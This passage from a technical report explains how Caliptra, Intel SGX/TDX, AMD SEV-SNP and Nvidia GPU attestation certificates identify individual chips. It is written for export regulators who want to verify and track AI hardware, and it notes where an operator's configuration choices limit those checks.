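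Some customers already have Venice processors. AMD (2026) announced the start of volume production in May, and XPU.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* (2026) described the family as shipping in late July. According to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, the 256-core model is targeted for the fourth quarter of 2026, and the full range should be available in 2027.

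AMD's Caliptra block is probably a version 1 design, because AMD's entry limits the quantum-resistant support to LMS, a hash-based signature scheme, while a project presentation from CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists a different scheme, ML-DSA, among the new features of version 2.0. If so, AMD's factories would have to protect the signing requests by some other means. Including the block also doesn't guarantee that AMD certifies the block's key and lets outside parties use it.

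Suppliers are more specific about smaller chips. PUFsecurity (2026), which sells circuits for generating and storing device secrets, reports that ASPEED has integrated PUFsecurity's technology into Caliptra products. ASPEED makes the management controllers that monitor and restart servers. Axiado has designed Caliptra into its platform-control chip. Like a discrete TPM, these chips could help identify a server but not the accelerators inside it.

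None of these companies names an AI accelerator on sale that contains Caliptra. Nvidia helped found the project, but that doesn't mean its GPUs contain Caliptra. According to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, its ConnectX-8 network adapter generates DICE-style certificates at each boot, but a chip can do that without Caliptra. As of October 2026, a regulator could reasonably expect to find Caliptra in some new AMD servers, but shouldn't assume that the GPUs in those servers have it.

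### What an open design proves

Caliptra's supporters argue that its openness makes the identity more trustworthy. The project told the Hot Chips (2023) conference that "transparency builds trust" and reduces what an auditor has to examine. Bryankel adds that outside firms check the design using mathematical proofs, and that the project publishes its tests and results. Companies that share one design can also focus their security work on it.

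Caspia Technologies (2026), an outside firm, ran its analysis tool on more than 300,000 lines of Caliptra's hardware code and reported 10 critical and over 50 high-priority findings. It described only one group of findings in detail, about how a controller encodes its internal states. The encoding could make it easier for an attacker to force the controller into a protected state with an electrical glitch. Caspia sells the tool and didn't demonstrate an attack, so the count may reflect the tool's settings more than flaws in Caliptra. But because the code is open, a rival firm or a government could repeat the analysis.

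The analysis applies to the published code, not to the physical chip that a regulator has to trust. CHIPS Alliance expects chipmakers to use the code without modification, but its specification doesn't cover the foundry's work or the physical protection of the circuit. An attestation can't verify either. If somebody added a hidden command to the circuit that reveals the UDS, the altered chip would derive the same keys as an unaltered one and report the same measurements, because the measurements cover firmware and settings, not transistors.

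A faithful copy of Caliptra also depends on the parts of the chip around it. For example, the security company Rambus sells a block that leaves the Caliptra core unmodified but handles its communication with the rest of the chip, according to EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust*. An auditor would have to inspect that block too. A laboratory could take sample chips apart and compare them with the chipmaker's layout, but this would destroy the samples, and the laboratory still couldn't be certain that the intact chips matched.

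Caliptra's openness helps even less with signing. A chipmaker generates its root key and certifies the keys below it in a procedure called a *signing ceremony*, ideally in front of witnesses. If a corrupt employee later gets the provisioning authority to certify a key held on an ordinary laptop, the certificate is worthless even if Caliptra's code is correct. CHIPS Alliance places the security of the manufacturing process outside the specification, so evidence that keys were certified properly would have to come from the chipmaker's records and from people allowed to inspect them.

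An inspector could start by comparing the number of initial certificates with the number of chips that left the factory. Many more certificates than chips would suggest that some certified keys don't belong to any chip. A small surplus would be hard to interpret, because some chips fail their final tests after the factory has certified them.

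## Intel's provisioning certificates for SGX and TDX

A Caliptra chip keeps its initial identity for life and signs the certificates below that identity at boot. Intel's design leaves more of the signing to Intel. A security update gives the processor a new device key, and Intel issues a separate certificate for each key from its own database.

Intel built the certificates for two kinds of confidential computing. *Software Guard Extensions* (SGX) let an application run sensitive code in an *enclave*, a protected region of memory that the operating system can't read. According to Intel, an enclave starts with no secrets, so its user can wait for an attestation before sending any. *Trust Domain Extensions* (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine, which Intel calls a *trust domain*, from the server's operator. An SGX enclave signs TDX attestations, so both technologies use the same device certificates.

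### The provisioning certification key

Each processor has a *provisioning root key* in its fuses. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, explain that Intel keeps a copy of this key. In the simplest case, a server with one processor, the processor derives the *provisioning certification key* (PCK) from the root key. Intel derives the same PCK from its copy and signs a certificate for it. On the processor, only the *provisioning certification enclave*, which Intel wrote and signed, can obtain the private half of the PCK.

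The PCK also depends on the processor's *trusted computing base* (TCB), which is the hardware, firmware and microcode that must be correct for the attestation to be trustworthy. Intel describes a TCB level with 16 security version numbers for parts such as the microcode, and one more for the certification enclave. An update raises these numbers only if it is relevant to security, so other updates don't change the PCK.

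Intel's copy of the root key lets it certify a processor's new key after an update without contacting the chip. In the toy function from the DICE example, suppose the root key is 5 and the TCB level is 7. Then 2⁵⁺⁷ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 19, so the PCK is 11. At level 8, 2⁵⁺⁸ = 8,192 leaves a remainder of 3, so Intel can calculate that the new PCK is 3. An updated processor can derive both keys, but one still at level 7 can't derive the level 8 key, because the hardware doesn't release keys for levels above its own. A signature with the level 8 key therefore proves that the processor is at level 8 or higher.

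The copies are also a target, because anyone who stole Intel's database could impersonate every processor in it.

Because Intel issues a certificate for each TCB level, one processor can have several valid certificates at once, so a registry needs an identifier that stays the same across them. The certificate format that Intel (2020) specified has a mandatory field for the *platform provisioning ID* (PPID), a 16-byte number that doesn't depend on the TCB. The PPID is unique to one processor package (the component that fits into a socket) or to one *platform instance* (a server whose processors share a set of keys). PCK certificates expire after about seven years, but a registry that used the PPID could keep its existing records when Intel issued new certificates.

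Another field, the *FMSPC*, describes the type of processor or platform. The letters stand for family, model, stepping (a revision of the silicon), platform type and custom SKU (a variant made for a particular customer). All machines of the same type have the same FMSPC, so it can't identify an individual chip. A verifier uses it to look up which firmware versions Intel considers current for that type.

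### From a quote to a status

Like a TPM, a TDX server produces quotes that its certified device key doesn't sign directly. Intel (2023) describes a setup phase before quoting, in which a *quoting enclave* on the server creates an attestation key. The quoting enclave then passes a short report on itself, including a hash of the key's public half, to the certification enclave, which signs the report with the PCK.

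An inspector can then check a trust domain as follows:

1. **Hardware report.** The trust domain hands the inspector's nonce to the *TDX module*, the software that isolates trust domains from the rest of the server. The module collects the trust domain's measurements, and the processor adds measurements of the module itself. The processor also attaches an authentication code that only an enclave on the same server can check.
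2. **Quoting enclave.** The quoting enclave checks the code, which confirms that the report comes from this server.
3. **Attestation key.** The quoting enclave signs the report with the attestation key. The server sends the resulting quote together with the PCK certificate, and the inspector tests the signature.
4. **PCK signature.** The inspector uses the PCK certificate to test the signature from the setup phase, and checks that the hash in it matches the attestation key. The inspector also compares the quoting enclave's measurements with Intel's reference values, because a modified quoting enclave could sign a false report.
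5. **Intermediate CA.** The inspector tests the signature on the PCK certificate. It comes from one of two intermediate authorities, the Processor CA for servers with one processor or the Platform CA for servers built for several.
6. **Intel root.** The inspector tests the signature on the intermediate certificate with Intel's root key.
7. **Revocation lists.** The inspector looks for the certificates on the lists that the root and the intermediate authority publish.
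8. **TCB information.** The inspector uses the FMSPC to find Intel's signed table of TCB levels for this type of machine, and compares it with the version numbers in the certificate and the quote.
9. **Final status.** The matching row gives a status, such as "UpToDate".

Intel provides a library that performs the inspector's part of these steps. The library doesn't check what the trust domain is running, so the inspector still has to compare the nonce and the measurements with the expected values. Intel also warns against relying on a trust domain in debug mode.

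To recognise a server, an export regulator needs only the nonce, the signatures, the revocation check and the PPID in the certificate. But the server's owner has to run the quoting service and connect it to the trust domain, so an owner who does not want to answer the regulator can leave the service off.

### Out of date and revoked

The table of TCB levels in step 8 runs from newest to oldest. The verifier reads down the table and stops at the first row where each of the machine's version numbers is at least as high as the row's. In a sample table from Intel, the newest row requires version 11 of the certification enclave and has the status "UpToDate". The next row requires version 5 and has the status "OutOfDate". All other numbers in the two rows are the same.

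Suppose three machines meet those other requirements. The one with version 11 matches the newest row, so it is up to date. The one with version 8 matches only the next row, so it is out of date. The one with version 4 matches neither row, so its TCB level is unsupported.

"OutOfDate" means the machine lacks security fixes that Intel currently enforces. Its processor is still a genuine Intel one, and the relying party can decide to accept it. Intel's library returns a date for the machine's TCB level, which a hospital could use to give its cloud provider a grace period for installing updates, or compare with the date of a security advisory to see whether the machine has the fix. "Revoked" is much more serious, and Intel defines it as a withdrawn TCB level on a platform that is not trustworthy.

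Both statuses describe a TCB level, so they apply to every machine of that type at that level. The revocation lists in step 7 apply to individual certificates. If Intel learned that someone had extracted one processor's key, it could put that processor's certificates on the list without affecting anyone else's. A regulator who wanted to block a single stolen server would need the list, because a status of "Revoked" would be too broad.

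Intermediate statuses cover machines that have the latest updates but may need different settings or extra protections in their software. A verifier that accepted only "UpToDate" would reject these machines too.

An out-of-date status is poor evidence of diversion, because honest data centres also install updates late. But if the missing update fixes a flaw that exposes the PCK, the identity check is weaker, because somebody else may have the key. Physical attacks can also expose keys, even on a machine whose status is up to date.

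The answer also depends on which version of the table the verifier requests. The "early" version commonly appears on the day Intel discloses a flaw. The "standard" version, which is the default, comes later to give operators time to install the fix. The documentation for Intel's certification service lists the usual delay as 12 months, while Intel's design guide for its caching software lists about six weeks. During that delay, the same quote can be out of date under the early table but still up to date under the standard one. An inspector concerned with the key's security should request the early table.

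### The certification service and the local cache

Intel publishes PCK certificates, revocation lists and TCB tables through an online service called the *Provisioning Certification Service*. The service is part of a package called *Data Center Attestation Primitives* (DCAP), which also includes the libraries for producing and checking quotes. Intel's older EPID scheme required customers to call an Intel service each time they verified a quote, and Intel designed DCAP to remove that requirement.

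A data centre can go further and keep local copies of Intel's data. Intel offers reference software for this, the *Provisioning Certificate Caching Service*, which can fill its cache in three ways:

- In LAZY mode it contacts Intel when a server asks for something that isn't in the cache or has expired.
- In REQ mode it contacts Intel when the operator installs a server, and afterwards answers from the cache alone.
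- In OFFLINE mode it never contacts Intel. An administrator exports the servers' details to a file, takes the file to a machine with internet access, downloads Intel's data and carries it back.

OFFLINE mode might suit a treaty inspection. Inspectors could bring Intel's signed data into a sealed facility and verify quotes there without an outside connection and without telling Intel which machines they were checking. They should bring their own copies of the data because the owner, who can't forge Intel's signature on a revocation list, could still supply an old list issued before Intel revoked the certificate in question.

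The data's expiry dates limit this trick. In Intel's sample, the next TCB table is due a month after the current one is issued. A verifier without a reliable clock can instead compare the sequence numbers of the tables and revocation lists with the numbers it expects.

Because of the cache, Intel also doesn't see most attestations. A server that moved from Singapore to Shenzhen with its certificates could keep producing quotes, and Intel would learn nothing from them. Intel has more contact with a server's owner after a serious flaw, when it starts a *TCB recovery* and publishes new certificates and tables. If the owner ignores these, the server's identity still works but is out of date.

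### Why the PPID travels encrypted

To get a certificate for a processor, the owner's software sends Intel the 16-byte PPID, encrypted with a 3072-bit RSA key. The encrypted version is 384 bytes long, and the software can't read the PPID from it.

The PPID is probably encrypted for privacy, which is also a concern with the TPM's endorsement key. It stays the same through every firmware update, and encryption stops ordinary software on the server from using it to track the machine.

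The encryption hides the PPID only until Intel sends back the certificate, which contains the number unencrypted. The cache operator can read it there, and so can anyone who receives a quote with the certificate attached. A regulator can therefore compare the PPID in the certificate with a registry without asking Intel to decrypt anything.

### A server with two processors

So far this section has described one processor with one PCK. Many data-centre servers have two processors, and the operating system moves programs between them. If each processor derived its own keys, an enclave that encrypted data on one could not decrypt it on the other. Johnson and colleagues wanted both processors to derive the same keys without either processor's hardware key leaving its package, so they introduced *platform keys* that the processors share.

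Intel's guide to servers with several processors describes the first start:

1. The processors confirm that they have compatible settings and generate random platform keys.
2. Each processor encrypts a copy of the platform keys with its own hardware key. The server's start-up firmware saves the encrypted copies in flash memory for later starts.
3. The processors' microcode writes a *platform manifest*. It describes every processor in the server and includes the platform keys, encrypted so that only Intel's registration service can read them.
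4. Each processor signs the manifest with its *platform registration key*, which it derives from its hardware key.
5. The owner sends the manifest to Intel. The registration service checks every signature against a database of certificates for registration keys. It also checks that Intel hasn't revoked any of the processors and that they belong together.
6. The service derives the server's PCK from the platform keys, and Intel issues a certificate for it.

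Intel couldn't prepare this certificate in advance because the platform keys didn't exist when the processors left the factory. If the owner never registers the server, it can still run enclaves but can't prove anything about them to outsiders.

Intel stores different data depending on how the owner registers the platform. In *direct registration*, the owner sends the manifest to the registration service, and Intel keeps the encrypted platform keys. The owner can later request certificates with the PPID alone. In *indirect registration*, the owner sends the manifest with a request for certificates. Intel uses the platform keys to make the certificates, then discards the keys and keeps some metadata about the platform. The owner has to save the manifest because Intel needs it again for every later request.

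The choice of registration method is permanent for that platform instance, and a field in the certificate records it. A cautious owner might prefer indirect registration, because someone who broke into Intel's database would find no platform keys for that server. The choice doesn't affect an inspector's check, because both kinds of certificate contain the PPID.

### One certificate for several chips

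The PCK certificate of a two-processor server identifies a set of platform keys, and the processors that hold those keys can change. The table below is based on Intel's description of each case.

| What the owner does | PPID | Processors in the server |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps the processors between sockets | Same | Same |
| Installs a security update | Same | Same |
| Removes one processor | Same | One fewer |
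| Replaces one processor, with Intel's approval | Same | One is different |
| Resets SGX to factory settings | New | Same |

The most awkward case for a registry is removal, where an owner could take one of the two processors out of an approved server and sell it. The server would still start normally, keep its PPID and produce quotes that pass verification. Johnson and colleagues require that a processor stop using its old server's keys once it moves to another machine. But the encrypted copies of those keys are in flash memory on the owner's board, so a regulator should test what happens when somebody copies them to a second board and installs the removed processor there.

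Some servers can accept a new processor without changing their platform keys. Intel checks the new processor and signs a *membership certificate*, and the processors already in the server then share the platform keys with it. The owner of a two-processor server could replace one processor this way and later the other, leaving a server with its original PPID but neither of its original processors. Intel would have approved both changes, so it could keep a record of them. A field in the PCK certificate shows whether a server can accept new processors this way, and a regulator could require servers that can't. In those servers, installing a new processor leads to new platform keys and a new registration.

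A factory reset deletes a server's stored platform keys, and at the next start the same processors generate new ones, with a new PPID. Intel provides the reset so that owners can recycle old servers. Someone could also use it to stop a server from matching its entry in a registry, but they would have to register the server with Intel again before it could produce acceptable quotes.

Each processor in these servers has a unique 128-bit registration ID and its own registration key, for which Intel issues a certificate. Registration uses these, but a quote is verified with the platform's PCK certificate, so an ordinary remote check doesn't examine them. A registry that tracked chips would also have to collect the platform manifests, and would need Intel's certificates to check the signatures in them.

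A manifest also becomes outdated once the owner changes the processors. An inspector on site could ask for a factory reset, which would produce a new manifest with signatures from whatever processors were present. Installing new microcode for a TCB recovery also produces a new manifest. Intel says TCB recoveries generally happen no more than twice a year, so a registry that relied on them might not detect a missing processor for six months or longer.

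These complications are common because Intel's list of multi-socket server platforms includes its Xeon Scalable line, which large AI servers often use to feed data to their accelerators. But the PCK certificate covers only the CPUs, so an owner could remove every GPU from such a server without changing its PPID.

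## AMD's chip and provider certificates for SEV-SNP

AMD's standard certificate covers exactly one chip, while an Intel PCK certificate can cover several processors in one server. AMD also offers cloud providers a second certificate, which names the provider but not the chip. The server's operator chooses which of the two AMD certificates outsiders see.

The chip and provider certificates both belong to *Secure Encrypted Virtualization–Secure Nested Paging* (SEV-SNP), which encrypts the memory of each virtual machine on an AMD EPYC server CPU with a separate key. SEV-SNP also stops the *hypervisor*, the operator's software that runs the virtual machines, from tampering with that memory. One example of such tampering is restoring an old copy of a page, which *coco with amd sev* (2025) calls a replay attack. The certificates identify CPUs, not AMD's Instinct accelerators.

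### From the root key to the chip

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) names the keys in the three-level chain for server CPUs. The *AMD root key* (ARK) signs a certificate for the *AMD SEV key* (ASK), and the ASK signs certificates for the *versioned chip endorsement keys* (VCEKs) of individual processors. A processor uses its VCEK to sign attestation reports.

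AMD has several roots, each covering one or more product lines. The Milan, Genoa and Turin generations of EPYC each have their own ARK and ASK, and the Siena line shares Genoa's. ARK and ASK certificates last 25 years, and VCEK certificates last seven.

The processor derives its VCEK from secrets unique to the chip and from its TCB version. On Milan and Genoa, that version consists of four numbers, one each for the boot loader, the operating system of AMD's security processor, the SEV-SNP firmware and the CPU's microcode. Turin adds a fifth. As with Intel's PCK, a security update that raises one of these numbers changes the key.

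### One processor, two certificates

Suppose a Milan processor has version 3 of the boot loader, 0 of the security processor's operating system, 8 of the SEV-SNP firmware and 115 of the microcode. The owner installs an update that raises the firmware number to 9. AMD can now issue two certificates for the same chip:

| Field | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Version numbers | 3, 0, 8, 115 | 3, 0, 9, 115 |
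| Public key | First VCEK | Second VCEK |
| Subject name | SEV-VCEK | SEV-VCEK |
| Serial number | 0 | 0 |
| Hardware ID | 3ac3… | 3ac3… |

A registry should identify chips by their *hardware ID*, which stays the same through every update. The subject name and serial number can't distinguish chips because they are the same in every VCEK certificate. On Milan, Genoa and Siena, the hardware ID is 64 bytes long. From Turin onwards it is a random 8-byte number, so somebody has to link it to a sales record to find out who bought the chip.

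AMD's revocation lists can't single out one processor. AMD publishes a list for each product line in the standard format, which identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number, and all the VCEK certificates in a product line have the same issuer and a serial number of zero. Intel can revoke one machine's certificates, but a regulator who wanted to block one AMD chip would have to keep a separate list of hardware IDs.

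An updated processor can still compute its earlier VCEKs, according to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025). The hypervisor sets a *reported TCB*, which determines the key that signs reports. An operator can therefore install an update and keep using the old key until customers have fetched the new certificate. The report also lists the current firmware version, so the verifier can see that newer firmware is running.

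That is convenient for operators, but it means a regulator should insist on a minimum reported version. If a flaw in the old firmware let somebody steal the first VCEK, the thief could use it to sign reports that list any current version, but couldn't compute the second VCEK.

### Requesting a certificate from AMD

AMD issues certificates through an online *key distribution service* (KDS). An inspector who has received a report from a Milan server could use it like this:

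1. The inspector checks that the report contains the right nonce. The virtual machine can put up to 64 bytes of its own data into a report, and this is where the nonce goes.
2. The inspector reads the processor's family and model numbers from the report and looks up the product name, "Milan".
3. The inspector copies the chip ID, which is the report's name for the hardware ID, and splits the reported TCB into its parts. On Milan this is an eight-byte number, with the boot loader in the lowest byte, the operating system in the next, and the SEV-SNP firmware and microcode in the top two.
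4. The inspector puts these values into a request:

   `vcek/v1/Milan/3ac3…6b5d?blSPL=3&teeSPL=0&snpSPL=8&ucodeSPL=115`

5. AMD's service generates a VCEK certificate for that chip and version, signs it with the ASK and returns it. Two further requests fetch the ASK and ARK certificates and the revocation list.
6. The inspector tests the report's signature with the VCEK, compares the hardware ID and version numbers in the certificate with those in the report, and follows the chain up to the Milan root.

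The version numbers are easy to forget. The IETF wiki gives a sample request from April 2025 that leaves them out, and AMD's service treats missing numbers as zero. The sample certificate is valid until April 2032, but it is presumably for the key that the processor would have at version zero. An inspector who made the same request would get a genuine certificate for the right chip, but could not use it to verify the signature on a report from an up-to-date processor.

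The inspector doesn't have to contact AMD for each check. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes an extended report that comes with certificates from the hypervisor. As with Intel's cached certificates, the operator can't forge the signatures. AMD also lets customers fetch certificates for firmware it hasn't released yet, but this may not always work, because AMD's error codes include one for version numbers above the latest.

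A regulator could use the service to check whether a hardware ID on an export form belongs to a real chip, because AMD returns an error for unknown devices. That wouldn't prove that the exporter had the chip, since the ID could come from somebody else's server. The regulator also couldn't use the service to find undeclared chips. According to the IETF wiki, the interface has no way to list certificates, and callers have to know the hardware ID already.

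AMD makes each VCEK certificate on request and doesn't store it. It does this without contacting the processor, so AMD, like Intel, must hold the chip's secrets or something computed from them.

### A key for the whole provider

A cloud provider can replace the VCEK with a *versioned loaded endorsement key* (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a secret seed that it keeps for each combination of provider and product line. All of a provider's Milan processors at the same firmware version therefore have the same VLEK.

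The provider loads it as follows:

1. The provider enrols with AMD, which creates the seeds.
2. For each processor, the provider sends AMD the chip ID and the TCB version.
3. AMD computes the key material for that version and encrypts it with a key derived from the chip's own secret, so no other processor can decrypt it.
4. The hypervisor passes the encrypted material to the processor's firmware. The firmware decrypts it and can then sign reports with the VLEK.

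The firmware deletes the VLEK when the operator shuts down SEV-SNP or when the reported TCB changes. The provider then has to load it again, using key material for the new version if the TCB has changed.

AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows a certificate chain with the same root as the VCEK's but a different intermediate key, the ASVK. The VLEK certificate has a provider ID instead of the VCEK certificate's hardware ID. AMD copies the provider ID from the certificate that the provider's computer presents when it connects to the key distribution service.

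AMD gives only a brief reason for the VLEK, which is that an operator may want a signing key that is "not chip unique". There are at least three plausible motives:

- **Less administration.** A provider with 10,000 Milan processors needs 10,000 VCEK certificates for each firmware version, but only one VLEK certificate.
- **Secrecy about the fleet.** With VCEKs, customers could compare hardware IDs to count a provider's servers or to find out that two of their virtual machines share a processor.
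- **Moving virtual machines.** A virtual machine can ask the firmware for an encryption key derived from the VCEK or the VLEK. A key derived from the VCEK is tied to one chip, while one derived from the VLEK should be available on the provider's other machines of the same type and version.

Provider certificates can also benefit customers, because a VCEK certificate proves that the processor is genuine but doesn't identify its operator. A hospital that has contracted with a particular cloud provider may care more about confirming the provider's name than about which of the provider's thousands of processors is running the job.

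### What a regulator loses

Suppose a provider has 1,000 approved Milan processors and secretly sells 200 of them. An inspector then sends 1,000 nonces. If the reports have VCEK signatures, they contain at most 800 different hardware IDs, which reveals the shortfall. If they have VLEK signatures, every report leads to the same certificate, so the remaining 800 processors can answer all 1,000 nonces without revealing the shortfall. Even a single processor could do so if the inspector gave it enough time.

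A report signed with the VLEK may still include the chip ID, because the field doesn't depend on which key signs. Genuine firmware would fill it in correctly, so the inspector in the example would still see only 800 IDs, but the certificate doesn't confirm any of them. Somebody who extracted the VLEK from one machine could forge reports with any chip ID, whereas somebody who extracted a VCEK could impersonate only the chip it came from.

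*CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP ATTESTATION_REPORT* (Glaze, 2025), a draft standard by a Google engineer, similarly has separate categories for identity "by chip" and "by CSP" (cloud service provider). Under the draft, verifiers must not put a report signed with a VLEK in the "by chip" category.

AMD still learns which chips a provider enrolls, because the provider has to submit each chip's ID to get the VLEK for it. A regulator could ask AMD to record those requests and compare them with export records. This would show which chips a provider had enrolled, but not whether it still had them, because the provider could presumably save the encrypted key material and reload it after a restart without another request to AMD.

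A regulator would ideally get both signatures, because together they connect a specific chip to a named provider. If the operator allows both keys, a virtual machine can request one report signed with the VCEK and another signed with the VLEK, each containing the inspector's nonce. The firmware also gives each virtual machine a report ID that lasts for its lifetime, so the inspector can confirm that both reports describe the same machine. A chip that had moved to a company outside AMD's programme could still produce the VCEK-signed report, but not the VLEK-signed one.

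### Hiding the chip ID

The operator can also mask the chip's identity with two system-wide settings. *MaskChipId* fills the chip ID field in every report with zeros. *MaskChipKey* stops the firmware from signing reports and fills the signature field with zeros. The Linux kernel documentation lists commands for changing the system-wide configuration and loading a VLEK, both of which the host runs without needing the virtual machine's consent.

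*MaskChipId* doesn't fully hide the chip's identity when the VCEK signs, because the VCEK certificate still contains the hardware ID. The inspector can no longer copy the ID from the report to request that certificate, but the operator can supply it. If the operator refuses, a regulator with a registry could request certificates for all the registered chips in advance and test the signature against each public key. A large registry would require many certificates, but the tests take little computation.

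Combining the signing key with the masks gives five cases:

| Signing key | Mask | Where the chip's identity appears |
|---|---|---|
| VCEK | None | In the report and the certificate |
| VCEK | Chip ID | In the certificate only |
| VLEK | None | In the report only |
| VLEK | Chip ID | Nowhere |
| None | Chip key | Nowhere that an inspector can verify |

Software that verifies reports must check the chip ID mask and the chip key mask separately. Under Glaze's draft, the chip ID counts as present whenever the chip key is unmasked, but AMD gives the ID its own setting. A verifier that followed the draft literally could mistake a field of zeros for a real ID and record every processor with a masked ID as the same chip.

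The firmware signs with the VLEK by default if one is loaded, and otherwise with the VCEK. A virtual machine can still request a VCEK signature when a VLEK is loaded. The operator can disable the VCEK for a particular virtual machine at launch, in which case requests for a VCEK signature return an error.

This last setting applies to each virtual machine separately, so a provider wouldn't have to give up its customers' privacy to satisfy a regulator. It could restrict customers to the VLEK, mask the chip ID in all reports, and run a small virtual machine with the VCEK enabled on each server for the inspector. The inspector would identify the chip from its VCEK certificate, and customers would see only the provider's name.

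The report should come from that virtual machine, not from the host. Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the host request reports about a virtual machine, but the firmware fills the nonce field in these reports with zeros, so an operator could save one before selling the processor and show it to an inspector months later.

Depending on how the operator configures it, the same AMD processor can identify itself as one particular chip, as some machine belonging to a provider, or not at all. The operator cannot use these settings to give a processor another chip's hardware ID. A regulator could therefore require VCEK signatures as a condition of an export licence and treat a VLEK signature or a blank field as a failure to comply. The operator would still have to choose the right settings.

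## Nvidia's device certificates from Hopper to Rubin

Export controls on AI chips mainly concern accelerators, which Intel's and AMD's CPU certificates don't identify. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have their own certificates. Nvidia brought confidential computing to GPUs with Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support for the two later generations, Blackwell and Rubin.

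Nvidia has published only an outline of the design, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed more of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They recorded the communication between an H100 and its driver, the software through which a computer controls a GPU, and compared the recordings with Nvidia's patents and talks. Their account of the certificates and reports is reliable because they extracted these themselves, but for the keys inside the chip they had to rely mostly on Nvidia's own descriptions.

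### Two keys and five certificates

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique, permanent *device identity key* into each H100's fuses. The GPU signs its reports with a separate *attestation key*, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, much as a DICE chip does, so changing the measured firmware changes the attestation key.

When a security update changes a CPU's key, Intel or AMD has to issue a new certificate. The H100 signs the certificate for its attestation key itself, with its device identity key, so it doesn't need Nvidia's help after an update. The full chain has five certificates:

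| Certificate | Whose key it certifies | Who signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The GPU's attestation key | The device identity key | GPU |
| Device identity | The GPU's device identity key | The provisioner | GPU |
| Provisioner | The authority that certifies individual GPUs | The model authority | Driver |
| Model | The authority for a GPU model | The root | Driver |
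| Root | Nvidia's root | Itself | Driver, but the verifier replaces it |

Nvidia's verification software discards the root certificate supplied by the driver and uses its own copy, because the driver runs on the machine being checked. A tampered driver could supply a false root and four more certificates leading from it to a key on a laptop rather than in a GPU, and every signature would be valid. The software can still accept the provisioner and model certificates from the driver, because forged ones wouldn't have signatures that lead to the real root.

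### Checking a report

An inspector with Nvidia's root certificate could check an H100 as follows:

1. The inspector collects the chain, replaces the root, and tests the signatures from the GPU's certificates up to the root.
2. The inspector asks Nvidia's OCSP service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The inspector sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with its attestation key. The inspector tests the signature, checks the nonce, and compares the firmware hash in the attestation certificate with the report.
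4. The inspector reads two version numbers from the report, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, which is the GPU's start-up firmware. Nvidia's reference-value service supplies a file of correct measurements for each.
5. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain. The inspector checks these too, again with a trusted copy of the root.
6. The inspector compares the report's 64 measurement records with the values in the two files. Each record contains a hash of a component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.

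Suppose the report had only three records, with two-character hashes:

| Record | Hash from the GPU | Driver file allows | VBIOS file allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a4 | a4 | – |
| 2 | 7c | – | 7c or 7d |
| 3 | e1 | e0 | – |

Records 1 and 2 match, but record 3 doesn't, so the GPU fails. It would also fail if both files set a value for the same record.

A GPU that fails step 6 has already passed the certificate and signature checks, so the failure doesn't mean that the GPU is fake. A regulator could accept the GPU's identity and ask about the firmware separately, but would be less confident that the firmware had handled the key properly.

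The revocation check in step 2 is important because a GPU's certificates may not expire within its useful life. In a sample result from Intel (2026), the certificate chains of two B200s, which are Blackwell GPUs, expire at the end of the year 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to withdraw their identities. The OCSP service reports the status of individual device certificates, so Nvidia should be able to revoke a single stolen GPU, which AMD can't do with a CPU.

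An inspector shouldn't copy the sample query in Nvidia's *API Documentation* for the service, because the query's options leave out the nonce and skip the check of the service's signature. An attacker who controlled the connection could then supply an old or invented answer.

Revoking a certificate doesn't switch off the GPU either. In confidential-computing mode, the GPU can't run workloads until the user or the user's management software marks it as ready, so an owner could presumably ignore a failed check and mark it as ready anyway. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a stricter process, in which a B200 releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, but the paper measured the B200's speed and didn't test its security.

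### Three candidates for the signer

The H100 contains three small processors that could plausibly sign its reports, and public accounts disagree about which one does:

- A talk at Nvidia's 2023 developer conference, which Gu and colleagues cite, assigns attestation to the *Foundation Security Processor* (FSP). This is the first of the three to start.
- Nvidia's patents assign it to the *Secure Processor* (SEC2), which also decrypts data sent to the GPU.
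- A reply in a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, assigns the signature to a partition of the *GPU System Processor* (GSP). Gu and colleagues attribute the information in this thread to an Nvidia engineer.

The certificate evidence doesn't settle the matter. Gu and colleagues link the device identity certificate to the GSP's read-only start-up code, but elsewhere they follow the patents and describe the device identity key as accessible only to SEC2. They argue that the choice between FSP and SEC2 makes no difference to security, because a user has to trust both. That is reasonable for a customer, but an auditor would still want to know which processor can use the attestation key. The GSP runs a large resource manager that ships with the driver, and a flaw in it would be more worrying if the GSP could use that key.

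Nvidia's closed firmware left other questions open. The forum thread gives the starting order as FSP, GSP and then SEC2, but Gu and colleagues couldn't observe how the GSP hands over to SEC2. They also read all 4,194,304 positions in the H100's main control area. In confidential-computing mode, 99.78% returned zero. A zero could mean that a register was hidden or didn't exist. Another 1,042 still returned values, and no public documentation explains what most of them do.

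Gu and colleagues found weaknesses in the protection of data travelling between the CPU and the GPU, such as leaving some information about commands unencrypted, but none exposed a device key. A study of finished GPUs can't show how the factory generated the device identity key or whether anyone kept a copy.

### Local verification and Nvidia's service

An owner can run the checks locally with Nvidia's open-source tools or send the evidence to the *NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service* (NRAS). Nvidia runs NRAS in a protected cloud enclave, and the service returns signed results called *tokens*. Nvidia describes the remote option as more secure in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

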